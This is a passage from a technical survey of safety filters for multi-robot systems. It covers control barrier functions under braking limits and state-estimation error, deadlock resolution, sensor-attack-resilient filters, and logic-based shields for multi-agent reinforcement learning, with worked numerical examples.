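The dangerous corridor state fails this test. At 5 m from a stationary robot, an approaching robot is limited to 2.8 m/s, whereas the original barrier allows 4 m/s. If a robot's program still has no solution, the robot brakes fully until it stops.

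The stricter barrier keeps robots farther apart even when they are not approaching each other. If two robots drive one behind the other, both at 2 m/s, it requires a gap of 3 m, while the original barrier allows 1 m. In a simulation of two robots that crossed paths, the stricter filter overrode the nominal actions for 5.4 seconds, against 4.5 seconds for the original. A relaxed version, which lets the program raise γ to loosen the constraint when necessary, intervened for only 2.9 seconds but does not guarantee a solution.

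The proof for the stricter barrier also has a gap. It relies on a lemma about two robots that start braking at the same moment. A robot brakes when its own program has no solution, but the proof does not cover the case where its neighbour's program may still have a solution with less than full braking. A cautious designer would make the neighbour brake too, which requires communication or a way to detect that the first robot has begun an emergency stop.

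*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that an optimization program always has a solution for a class of systems in which several quantities must each stay between a lower and an upper limit. However, the proof puts no limit on the size of the controls, and in the corridor the collision is unavoidable because acceleration is limited.

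### Looking ahead to avoid a conflict

Some recent filters try to detect conflicts between constraints before they happen. In *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Yang and He (2026) calculate the surplus by which each allowed acceleration satisfies each constraint. They find the smallest surplus for each acceleration, then choose the acceleration for which it is largest. The joint margin is that acceleration's smallest surplus. If it is negative, no allowed acceleration satisfies every constraint.

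In the test case, a drone must stay within 500 m of each of two radio stations 200 m apart. It is flying away from both at about 20 m/s, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² along each axis and chooses a new action every half second. An ordinary filter lets the drone speed up because the joint margin is 12 m/s². One step later, the margin is −0.19 m/s². The drone could still meet either constraint alone by braking and steering towards that station, but it cannot steer towards both because they lie on opposite sides of its path.

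Yang and He's filter computes nine possible actions, ranging from the best one for the task to the one with the largest current margin. It predicts the joint margin one step after each action and picks the action closest to the best one for the task that still leaves enough margin. In the test case, the chosen action is three eighths of the way along that range, and the next margin is 1.46 m/s².

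They also simulated four drones that had to reach a ship while maintaining radio links. From 20 starting states, the ordinary filter ran out of solutions every time, and the new one completed the task every time. When the ship was 10% closer, the two filters behaved identically. The starting positions differed by at most 2 m in each coordinate, so the 20 runs are nearly repeats of one scenario. The method looks only one step ahead and has no proof of recursive feasibility, so a drone that needs several seconds to stop could still enter a state from which every path leads to a conflict.

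*A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. It derives a condition on the robots' predicted positions, λd² ≥ D², where d is the current distance between two robots and D is the safe distance, and sets λ to 0.5. But with a constant λ, the condition contains no prediction and only increases the safe distance by 41%. Two robots that must stay 1 m apart satisfy it at a distance of 1.5 m, even if each is about to move half a metre towards the other. The extra distance helps against measurement errors but leaves the robots fewer allowed actions in a crowd.

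### Safe robots that never arrive

Even if the program always has a solution, that solution may be to stand still. Suppose two robots meet head-on in an open hall, each with its goal directly behind the other. Once they have stopped 1 m apart, the barrier condition prevents them from accelerating towards each other. Both policies still output an acceleration of 1 m/s² straight ahead. The closest allowed action is zero acceleration, because adding a sideways component would move the action further from the policy's output. The robots therefore stay where they are, although there is room to pass on either side. A central program would do the same, since its objective does not favour either side.

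Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, describe a deadlock as a balance of forces, in which the constraints push each robot back as hard as its goal pulls it forward. They prove that the deadlocked states lie on the boundary of the safe set. Deadlocked robots therefore have no safety margin to absorb even a small sensor error.

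In the examples in *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), symmetry always led to deadlock, but adding randomness did not always prevent it. Random sidesteps can fail because both robots in the hall may step north and still block each other.

Wang and colleagues therefore make every robot follow the same traffic rule. When a robot has stopped although its policy commands it to move, the filter turns its nominal action to the left. In the hall, the robot heading east then moves north and the one heading west moves south, so they circle each other clockwise and pass. If constraints from two neighbours hold a robot in place, the filter loosens the constraint on its left and tightens the one on its right. The rule does not help a robot whose constraints leave it no room to move, and that robot stays where it is.

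They prove that the rule gives a stuck robot a nonzero acceleration, but not that the robot reaches its goal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that robots may keep moving without ever arriving, which is called livelock. Grover and colleagues prove a stronger result for their method, which makes robots rotate around each other until they can all reach their goals. They demonstrate it with two and three robots. The number of possible deadlock arrangements grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots, and the analysis is already difficult with four.

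Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, prevent deadlock by treating the robots unequally from the start. The robots drive along straight corridors that cross in one place, and only one may be in the crossing zone at a time. The quadratic program's objective includes a weight for each ordered pair of robots, which makes one of the two more likely to yield. The crossing order can still change. In one simulation, the robot with priority broke down 10 m before the crossing, and the other went first.

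They prove that the robots can never all remain at rest before the crossing if every robot's nominal action at rest is to accelerate and one robot has priority over all the others. Whenever all the robots are at rest, the program gives at least one of them a positive acceleration. The barrier constraint cannot block this because it contains a slack variable and because a stationary robot's acceleration has no immediate effect on h in their barrier.

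Because the robots' braking is limited, some slack is unavoidable however heavily the program penalises it. Rostomyan and colleagues calculate the largest slack that can occur and enlarge the safety margin to cover it, so the robots must keep farther apart. In their simulations, with two robots of 1 m radius, the margin is 4 m. The method also needs a central controller that knows every robot's state, so the robots lose the independence that dividing the pair constraint had given them. The proof rules out a permanent standstill, but not robots that stop and start for ever.

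## Proofs for barrier functions when the state is only estimated

The proofs above evaluate h at the true state. Suppose instead that the two robots with 1 m/s² brakes estimate that they are 5 m apart and closing at 3.5 m/s, but the true gap is 4 m. As before, their filter computes h = 0.5, so it accepts the state as safe and requires 1.625 m/s² of combined braking. The true value of h is 2√3 − 3.5, or about −0.04. The robots need 3.06 m to stop but have only 3 m before they reach the 1 m limit, so they will break it even if they brake fully and immediately.

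A guarantee therefore needs a bound ε on the estimation error, which is the same as the perturbation budget. If the distance reading is off by at most 1 m, a reading of 5 m means a true gap between 4 and 6 m. The robots must be able to stop from 4 m, so their closing speed may be at most 2√(4 − 1) ≈ 3.46 m/s, instead of the 4 m/s that an exact reading would allow.

The barrier condition changes in the same way. Because it is linear in the control u, one can write it as p(x) + q(x)·u ≥ 0. Here q(x) gives the effect of the control on h, and p(x) collects everything else, including κ(h(x)). The robust version requires this of every state ξ that the estimate x̂ allows:

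p(ξ) + q(ξ)·u ≥ 0 for every ξ with ‖ξ − x̂‖ ≤ ε

The true state is one of these, so the ordinary condition holds there and the earlier invariance proof still works.

For two robots on a line, q is constant and p falls as the gap shrinks, so the robust condition only needs to be checked at the smallest possible gap. The robots can brake at a combined 2 m/s² at most. At a reading of 5 m and a closing speed of 3.4 m/s, the ordinary filter requires 1.48 m/s² and the robust filter requires 1.96 m/s². At the same reading and 3.5 m/s, the robust filter has no solution, even if the robots are actually 5 m apart and in no danger. Robots that obey the robust condition also stop when the measured gap reaches 2 m, although the true gap may be 3 m.

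In most systems q changes with the state too, and the condition then contains infinitely many different inequalities. Researchers have proposed several replacements that a computer can check quickly. Those in the next four subsections apply to a single controlled system. All come with a proof except the last, which relies on a neural network. A team counts as a single system only if a central computer controls every robot from one joint estimate.

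### Measurement-robust barriers

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, evaluate the condition at the estimate and subtract the most that the error could cost:

p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u ≥ ε(A + B‖u‖)

A and B are Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast p and q can change with the state. Any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies this inequality keeps the original safe set forward invariant. The term B‖u‖ penalises strong actions, because an error in q matters more when u is large. With unlimited controls, the inequality has a solution if ε is smaller than ‖q(x̂)‖/B or p(x̂)/A. The first condition means that the control has a dependable effect on h, and the second that the system is safe without it.

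The steepest slope anywhere sets A, which can make the filter far too cautious. For the two robots at 3.4 m/s, p changes by up to 1.69 m/s² per metre when the gap is between 4 and 6 m. Subtracting that from the value at 5 m gives required braking of about 3.2 m/s², although 1.96 m/s² would be enough and the robots can brake at only 2 m/s². No finite A exists over the whole safe set, because the slope of the braking-distance barrier grows without limit as the gap approaches 1 m. The theorem does not cover that barrier unless a designer smooths it first.

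Dean and colleagues consider states estimated from camera images. They assume that each image determines the true state uniquely, and they work out how many training images an estimator needs near each state to keep ε small enough. In a simulation, they trained an estimator on 800 labelled images of a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. The Segway left the safe set under the ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the measurement-robust one. The largest error in the safe run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter assumed, so the theorem does not strictly apply to that run.

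### Fixed margins, and margins tuned online

A wrong estimate does harm only by changing the action. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, build their robust barrier on this observation. Let σ be the largest change in the filter's output that the estimation error can cause. Their condition adds two margins with positive constants m₁ and m₂:

p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u ≥ m₁‖q(x̂)‖ + m₂‖q(x̂)‖²

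If σ is at most m₁, the original safe set stays forward invariant. If σ is larger, the guarantee covers only an enlarged set, in which h may fall as low as κ⁻¹(−(σ − m₁)²/(4m₂)). The designer can build the filter without knowing ε, but needs ε to determine what the filter guarantees.

Any ordinary barrier function works if the controls have no limits, but real braking force is limited. At the edge of their safe set, the two robots must already brake fully, so they cannot brake harder to meet any added margin.

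A constant margin also works poorly at some distances. For robots on a line, it lowers the permitted speed by a fixed amount from the limit computed from the estimate. Subtracting 0.54 m/s gives the correct 3.46 m/s at a reading of 5 m. But if the reading stays 1 m too high and both policies keep commanding forward motion, the robots stop with a true gap of about 7 cm. Protecting the 1 m minimum gap all the way to standstill would require subtracting 2 m/s, which cuts the permitted speed at a reading of 5 m to 2 m/s.

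Larger constants are not always safer. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that larger constants can make the filter's output more sensitive to the estimate, which raises σ. In their simulation of a robot in a corridor, with both constants set to 2 and a small error, the robot stayed near the middle and barely followed its path.

In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) keep the same inequality but choose new constants at every step. Their program samples states around the estimate, computes the filter's output at each, and takes the largest difference in output as σ. It then searches a grid for the constants that enlarge the safe set least. The search took about 13 ms on their robot, within the 20 ms available per step.

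They tested it on a tracked robot that had to pass two obstacles on a raised platform. Without margins, the robot fell off. With fixed margins, it stayed safe but deviated from its reference for 35.8 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds with the tuned margins. However, the sampled σ can miss the true maximum, and the error bound was a 95% confidence interval from the robot's position estimator, while the theorem requires a bound that always holds. The test therefore supports the method but does not meet the theorem's conditions.

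### Filters that check every possible state

*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara et al., 2026) solves the robust condition directly. Each possible state ξ gives a point (q(ξ), p(ξ)), and the paper proves that replacing these points with their convex hull, the smallest convex shape around them, leaves the allowed actions unchanged. If the hull has flat sides, the infinitely many inequalities become a quadratic program. If it is an ellipsoid, they become a semidefinite program, which is slower to solve. Most hulls are neither, so the designer encloses the hull in one of these two shapes, which makes the controller somewhat more cautious.

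One of their examples shows how conservative the other methods can be. A one-dimensional system must keep x between −1 and 1. The estimate is 1, and the true value lies between 0.95 and 1.05. The control has no effect on h at x = 1, and its effect changes sign there. The control u = 2 satisfies the barrier condition for every possible x, but the measurement-robust condition has no solution. A method that combines the worst p with the worst q also fails, because the two come from different states.

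The safe set is forward invariant if the program always has a solution and the resulting controller is sufficiently smooth. Tan and colleagues leave the first condition, recursive feasibility, open, and the two robots show why it is hard to guarantee. Suppose the robots are 5 m apart, the sensor reads 5 m, and they close at 3.4 m/s, which the robust filter permits. A moment later their gap and speed have barely changed, but sensor error lowers the reading to 4 m, still within the 1 m error bound. The gap could now be 3 m, where the speed limit is 2.83 m/s, so the program has no solution. A filter that also used the earlier reading could rule out gaps much below 4 m, and its program would have a solution, though by a small margin.

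An obstacle straight ahead causes a different difficulty. If the robot is unsure of its sideways position, it may need to steer left from some possible states and right from others. No single steering action works for all of them, so the robot slows down or stops.

### A learned margin

To avoid this indecision, Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, take the worst case only in the part that does not involve the control:

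min over ξ of p(ξ) + q(x̂)·u ≥ 0

They call this a drift-measurement-robust barrier. It trusts the estimate about which way to steer, so the inequality alone does not guarantee safety. After solving for u, the filter can compute how far the control's effect might fall short of the expected one:

G(u) = q(x̂)·u − min over ξ of q(ξ)·u

If the left side of the condition is at least G(u), the action satisfies the barrier condition at every possible state. For the two robots on a line, q is constant, so G is zero and the certificate always holds. In the plane, the certificate can fail, and then the action may or may not be safe.

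Their neural measurement-robust barrier replaces the minimisation with a network's output ρ:

p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u ≥ ρ(x̂, e)

The vector e contains the error bound for each coordinate, and ρ is never negative. The network first learns to imitate the worst-case calculation. Further training on simulated runs penalises collisions in the true state, changes to the nominal action, and large values of ρ, so the margin shrinks where it is unnecessary. The method has no formal guarantee, because ρ can be too small in states unlike those in training.

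Rober and colleagues compared the filters on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to fly past an obstacle. The table gives their results for 1,000 flights per filter, with the error parameter at 0.3, the larger of the two settings they report for the drone.

| Filter | Unsafe flights | Safe but late | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
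| Fixed margins, both 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed margins, both 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Margins tuned online | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Every possible state (duality) | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Drift-measurement-robust | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Neural measurement-robust | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The tuned margins did well at small errors but poorly here, as expected of a method that guarantees only an enlarged set in this case. The neural barrier had no failures in 1,000 flights, but its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to errors like those in the simulation, which drew a random bias for each flight. An adversary would choose the bias, and might find states where ρ is too small.

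On a real four-legged robot with drifting position estimates and an added 15 cm bias, the ordinary barrier led to three collisions in ten runs and the neural one to none. If the two barriers were equally good, all three collisions would still occur with the ordinary one about 10% of the time.

### When neighbours read different gaps

Robots that divide a pair constraint each compute their share from their own estimate. Suppose the true gap is 5 m and the closing speed is 3.4 m/s, so the pair must brake by a total of 1.48 m/s². Robot 1 estimates the gap as 4 m, computes a total of 1.96 m/s² and takes half, 0.98. Robot 2 estimates 6 m, computes a total of 0.29 and takes 0.14. Together they brake at 1.13 m/s², about a quarter less than the constraint requires. The two errors are equal and opposite but do not cancel, because the required braking is not proportional to the gap. The robots could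 still stop in time at this moment, but h is falling faster than the condition allows, so the proof no longer guarantees their safety.

Most proofs for divided constraints exclude this case by assumption:

- Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GJK-CBF*, which handles robots of many convex shapes, assume that each robot knows the current states of all the robots it must avoid, and that messages arrive without loss or delay.
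- *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) assigns the two robots shares that add up to one. The two local constraints then recover the joint one, provided that both robots start from the same joint constraint.
- *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) allows for uncertainty with a constraint that must hold with a chosen probability. The robots still need to know each other's shares, either from a rule fixed in advance or by communication.

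In *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each agent an observer that estimates the states of all the others, including pedestrians or human drivers whom nobody controls. Agents may therefore disagree about one another's states, but the proof assumes that every controlled agent knows the current value of the barrier function h. Peng and colleagues consider this reasonable for collision avoidance because robots can measure their distance directly. In the example above, however, the robots disagree about that distance.

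In *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025), a robot that cannot compute a barrier value uses an estimate of it. A lemma shows that if all the robots satisfy their local constraints, the team satisfies the joint constraint computed with the estimate, even if the estimate is wrong. If the estimate is too high, the team can still violate the joint constraint computed with the true value.

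Agreement is not strictly necessary. Suppose the robots fix their shares w₁ and w₂ in advance, with w₁ + w₂ = 1, and robot i satisfies

qᵢ(ξ)·uᵢ + wᵢp(ξ) ≥ 0

for every state ξ that its own estimate allows. The true state is in both robots' sets, so both inequalities hold there, and adding them gives the pair constraint. In the example with a 1 m error bound, robot 2 must allow for a gap of 5 m and brakes at 0.74 m/s². Robot 1 must allow for 3 m, finds no solution and brakes fully. The total of 1.74 is more than enough. The price is that robots run out of solutions more often, as robot 1 does here.

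Each robot's set must also cover its neighbour's error. *Robust Multi-Agent Safety via Tube-Based Tightened Exponential Barrier Functions* (2025) argues similarly for disturbances that separate copies of a single-agent filter cannot enforce a pair constraint, because the constraint involves the uncertainty of both agents. If two robots each know their own position to within 0.5 m, the computed gap between them may be off by 1 m. A robot that allows only for its own error would permit 3.74 m/s at a computed gap of 5 m, when the safe limit is 3.46 m/s.

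### Corrupted sensors

False sensor data can make a safety filter accept an unsafe action. An error bound does not protect against an attacker who can change a reading by any amount, so the defence has to compare readings from different sensors.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, design a barrier-function filter for drones whose sensors may be corrupted. They assume that at most s of the p sensors are corrupted, that the noise in the others stays within a known limit, and that the readings would still determine the state if any s sensors were removed. The filter checks every group of p − s sensors and discards those whose recent readings no single state could explain to within the noise limit. Each remaining group yields a plausible state, with a region around it to allow for noise. At least one group contains only uncorrupted sensors, so one of these regions always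 contains the true state. The filter then makes the smallest change to the nominal action that satisfies a robust barrier condition for every region.

For example, suppose a robot has three distance sensors, each accurate to 0.1 m unless corrupted, and at most one is corrupted. They read 5.0, 5.1 and 9.0 m. Only the first two can both be right, so the true distance is between 5.0 and 5.1 m. With just two sensors, reading 5.0 and 9.0 m, the robot could not tell which was right and would have to stay safe for both distances.

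Under the theorem, the drone stays safe if the filter's program always has a solution. Tan and colleagues describe this condition as hard to verify. For some corruptions, no action is safe for every plausible state, and their drone then receives a command to stop moving. The theory also assumes a linear model, which they obtain by letting the drone's existing autopilot handle the faster, nonlinear part of its motion.

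In flight, the drone had to stay inside a square 6 m wide while one of its eight position and velocity readings was corrupted. With an ordinary filter, it left the square under three of the four types of corruption. The secure filter, switched on partway through, brought it back and kept it inside in all four cases. This was an easy test of the comparison step because the second set of readings was copied from the first rather than measured by separate sensors. Two real sensor units would disagree slightly even without an attack, which would make a corrupted reading harder to rule out.

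The number of groups to check grows quickly. The drone's filter checks eight, but a filter for 20 sensors, of which five may be corrupted, would have to check 15,504. The proof covers a single vehicle. In a team, one compromised robot could falsify every value it sends to its neighbours, so a designer who extended the method to teams would have to count all those values among the s corrupted readings.

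## Shields derived from a written safety rule, for one controller and for many

An algorithm works out which actions a shield allows from a rule written in logic, such as "the robots never collide", and a model with finitely many states and actions. A barrier filter instead requires someone to find a suitable function h first.

### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

Designers write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Shields use its safety fragment, which contains the rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. One example is "Stay out of the loading bay until the light has turned green", because a robot that enters early has broken the rule whatever it does afterwards. The fragment excludes "Reach the goal eventually", because a robot that has not arrived yet may still do so.

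A program then translates the rule into an automaton, a state machine that checks at each step whether the rule still holds. The automaton for the loading bay has three states. It starts in "waiting" and moves to "released" when the light turns green, or to "broken" if the robot enters before then. Once it reaches "released" or "broken", it stays there.

Next, the algorithm pairs every state of the automaton with every state of the environment model. With 80 model states, this product has 240 states. The algorithm treats the product as a game in which the agents choose an action and the environment chooses any state that could follow, regardless of its probability.

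Let Post(x, a) be the set of states that can follow action a in state x. The algorithm starts with the set W₀ of all states in which the rule still holds, and repeatedly removes those from which the agents cannot be sure of staying inside the set:

Wₖ₊₁ = {x in Wₖ : some action a has Post(x, a) ⊆ Wₖ}

Because there are finitely many states, this stops at some set W, the winning region. In each state x of W, the shield allows the actions a with Post(x, a) ⊆ W. Every allowed action keeps the system in W, so W is forward invariant.

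For example, suppose a robot drives along a row of cells towards a parked robot. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it changes its speed by at most one, then moves at the new speed. The rule is that it never hits the parked robot.

The first round removes the states in which even braking causes an immediate collision. These are speed 2 with no free cells ahead and speed 3 with fewer than two. The second round removes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking there leads to speed 2 with none. The third round removes nothing, so the robot needs at least one free cell at speed 2 and three at speed 3.

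At speed 2 with five free cells, the shield allows braking and coasting but blocks accelerating, because that would leave the robot at speed 3 with only two free cells. The algorithm in effect computes the braking distance, so no one has to derive a formula for it.

### One shield for the whole team

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj et al., 2021) applies this method to teams. A central shield checks each joint action before the agents carry it out. If the action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible, and penalises the agents it corrected so that they learn to avoid such actions.

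Suppose two robots occupy neighbouring cells of a corridor and each tries to move into the other's cell. If the shield stops only one of them, the other will still collide with it. If there is room, the shield can instead make one robot turn back and let the other advance, which changes only one action, whereas a barrier filter could leave them in deadlock.

Both kinds of shield were tested on four grid maps with two robots each, using CQ-learning, a method in which agents consider each other only where conflicts arise. The table gives averages over ten test episodes in each of ten runs. No collisions occurred under either kind of shield.

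| Map | Collisions without a shield | Steps without a shield | Steps, central shield | Steps, factored shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

The central shield shortened the routes on three of the four maps, perhaps because the agents no longer had to learn from collisions. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues instead raised the penalty for collisions without a shield, for agents that learn independently, collisions still occurred, and on two maps the agents stopped reaching their targets.

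However, they could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps. With 40 free cells, going from two agents to four increases the number of joint positions from 1,600 to 2.56 million and the number of joint actions from 25 to 625.

Factored shielding instead divides the map among several shields. In these tests, each shield covered a block of three by three cells and checked only the robots inside it. A robot can cross a border only if both the shield it is leaving and the shield it is joining permit the move. Otherwise it stays where it is, so the shield it is trying to leave keeps other robots out of its cell until the robot has left.

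With factored shields, four agents trained by MADDPG had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes on either of two navigation tasks. Without shields, they had about 207 collisions on one task and 14,419 on the other. The shielded team earned a lower reward on the second task.

### Shields that merge and split

Factored shields cause delays at their borders. If two robots drive in convoy across a border, the shield for the region they are leaving has no information about whether the leader will get through, so it holds the follower back. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), the shields move with the robots. Each shield covers the states its robot can reach in the next k steps. Shields merge into one when their robots come close, and split when the robots separate. If the whole team gathers in one place, the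 method becomes a central shield, with the same growth in computation.

Xiao and colleagues simulated teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents with momentum in a continuous space, on two navigation tasks. Teams with dynamic shields had no collisions in ten test runs per setting, and neither did teams with a filter based on barrier functions. Teams of 12 MADDPG agents that relied on penalties averaged 38 collisions on one task and 44 on the other. At that size, the shielded teams earned slightly more reward than those with the barrier filter, but the differences were within the variation between runs.

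The limited lookahead weakens the guarantee. If the robot accelerates from speed 2 with five free cells, it can still avoid a collision for two steps, so a shield with k = 2 allows this. The robot then collides at the third step whatever it does. Xiao and colleagues present a proof of safety at every step, but it does not show that a shield rebuilt after k steps will start in a state from which it can still ensure safety. In this example k = 3 is enough. In general, k must be large enough for the shield to detect every collision while the robot can still avoid it.

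### Giving each agent its own list

Central, factored and dynamic shields all check several agents' proposed actions before any agent moves, which requires communication at every step. A decentralised shield gives each agent its own list of allowed actions. The agents then choose independently, so every combination of choices from the lists must be safe.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the drawback with two agents in a state x. Each chooses 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. The agents could be two robots at opposite ends of a narrow aisle, where 1 means "enter" and 0 means "wait". The team's reward is highest for (1,0), in which agent 1 enters and agent 2 waits.

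A central shield allows three joint actions: (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), where 0 means wait. A purely local shield permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does. Action 1 is unsafe if both robots take it, so the local shields allow only (0,0), and both robots wait forever.

No pair of lists can reproduce the central shield, because if both lists contain 1, the agents may play (1,1). But giving agent 1 the list {0,1} and agent 2 the list {0} is better than giving both {0}, because the team can then play (1,0) as well as (0,0), and both are safe.

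Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find such lists by starting from a safe joint action and adding individual actions to the agents' lists as long as every combination stays safe. In this example, the result depends on the order in which actions are added. Adding agent 1's action 1 first keeps the team's best joint action, (1,0), whereas adding agent 2's action 1 first produces the lists {0} and {0,1}, which exclude it.

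The method adds an action only if each agent can still work out the shield's next state from its own observations. Otherwise the agents might consult lists that belong to different states. Agents with these shields performed about as well as agents with central shields in several tasks. According to a poster by Melcer (2024) on grid tasks with and without momentum, they had no collisions in training or evaluation, while agents without a shield had thousands in training.

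### Promises in a fixed order

An agent can often do more if it can rely on what the others will do. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, show this with a line of cars. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which it must keep above 0 and below 200 m.

A car in the middle cannot guarantee this alone, because if the car behind hits it, both stop and it can no longer keep the required distance from the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore fix an order from back to front. The last car's shield guarantees that it never hits the car ahead, without relying on the other cars' guarantees. The next car's shield assumes this guarantee and adds its own, and so on to the front. Each car may rely only on guarantees earlier in the order, so the reasoning is not circular.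 The cars do not need to exchange messages while driving.

Computing a shield for each car takes far less time than computing a central shield for all of them. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, with a maximum gap of 200 m. After 12 hours, the computation was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes and the shields for individual cars took 3 seconds. At 200 m, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

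They then trained the cars one after another, each with its shield, to keep the gaps small. The lowest average cost from this training was 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded cars that acted at random. The best MAPPO policy without a shield reached 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. In other runs, MAPPO's cost often exceeded 100,000, mainly because of penalties for unsafe gaps.

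In the second test, ten units of a chemical plant had to keep their tanks from overflowing, and two of them also had to supply customers without running dry. Computing the shields took less than a second. Here the shielded units beat the best MAPPO policy even on cost, 172 to 291. A shielded policy that chose the actions of all ten units together had a cost of 292, probably because it had too many joint actions to learn from.

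Brorholt and colleagues wrote the guarantees by hand and describe finding them as an art. The fixed order also excludes tasks in which agents depend on each other.

### Promises that depend on one another

In general, two agents cannot justify their promises by relying on each other's. If robot 1 is safe provided that robot 2 is, and vice versa, both may still crash. Adalat and colleagues avoid this problem by checking all the promises at once. They call a set of promises, one per agent, a contract. Each promise has its own automaton, and the product combines these automata with the environment model.

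The algorithm removes states as before, but with a stricter test. It keeps a state x only if there are nonempty lists of actions A₁, …, Aₙ, one for each agent, such that every joint action with one action from each list leads only to states it also keeps. It certifies the contract if the starting state remains and the promises together imply the team's safety rule. All promises hold at the start, and every joint action from the lists preserves them for another step, so they always hold.

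In the two-agent case, agent 2 promises to always play 0. Its list of allowed actions is then {0} and agent 1's is {0,1}, so the team can play (1,0) again, while (1,1) remains blocked.

Before training, a program checks a set of candidate contracts and keeps those it can certify. During training, another algorithm switches between the certified contracts to find which gives the highest team return. It switches only between episodes, so the agents need to communicate about the contract only then. If some certified contract allows the best safe policy, the best policy under the certified contracts is equally good, but there is no proof that training will find it.

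Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments:

| Environment | Safety rule | Contracts considered | Certified | Do local shields exist without promises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Gaps stay within limits | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Flatland (trains) | No train is deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempts to lift food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
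| Pressure Plate | The runner can always go back | 2 | 1 | No |
| RWARE (a warehouse) | Robots make way for loaded ones | 1,369 | 16 | No |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to the goal. The runner must always have a way back until it arrives. Under the contract, the door-holders promise to stay on their plates. Without that promise, a holder might walk away at any moment, so the substitute shield used for comparison keeps the runner out of the doorways, and the runner can never reach the goal.

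Where ordinary local shields existed, contracts earned higher rewards than those shields did, approaching the rewards of a shielded central policy. The environments were small, with three agents in Pressure Plate and two learning agents in each of the others. Each setting had three training runs. Training took about an hour per run with or without contracts, not counting the search for contracts. The method is more flexible than the fixed order, but Adalat and colleagues did not show that it can handle ten cars.

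The rule for Flatland also shows how a shield can prevent deadlock. A finite model can mark the states in which trains block one another, and the rule can forbid those states, just as it forbids collisions. The rule cannot prevent livelock, in which trains keep moving but never arrive, because any violation of a safety rule must occur within a finite number of steps, and no finite number of steps is enough to establish that a train will never arrive.

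### When one agent misreads the state

Suppose there is a second state y, in which the aisle is wide and all four joint actions are safe. Agent 2 must commit to playing 0 in x, but may play any action in y. The true state is x, but agent 2's sensor reports y.

Agent 1 reads x correctly and enters, relying on the promise. Agent 2 looks up its list for y, finds {0,1}, and may enter too. The unsafe joint action (1,1) is now possible, although both agents chose from the lists their shields gave them. Adalat and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it requires every joint action to come from the lists for the true state.

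The joint actions that each design allows when the true state is x are as follows:

| Design | Both agents read x | Only agent 2 reads y | Both agents read y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shields without promises | (0,0) | (0,0), (0,1) | All four |
| Agent 2 promises 0 in x only | (0,0), (1,0) | All four | All four |
| Agent 2 promises 0 in every state | (0,0), (1,0) | (0,0), (1,0) | (0,0), (1,0) |

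The cautious local shields keep the system safe when one agent makes a mistake, because the other agent still waits. They rule out the best joint action because each allows for a partner that might do anything, including misread the state. The promise makes that action available again by removing this protection. A central shield that reads y would also allow all four actions, but one with a separate, accurate reading of x blocks (1,1) whatever the agents believe.

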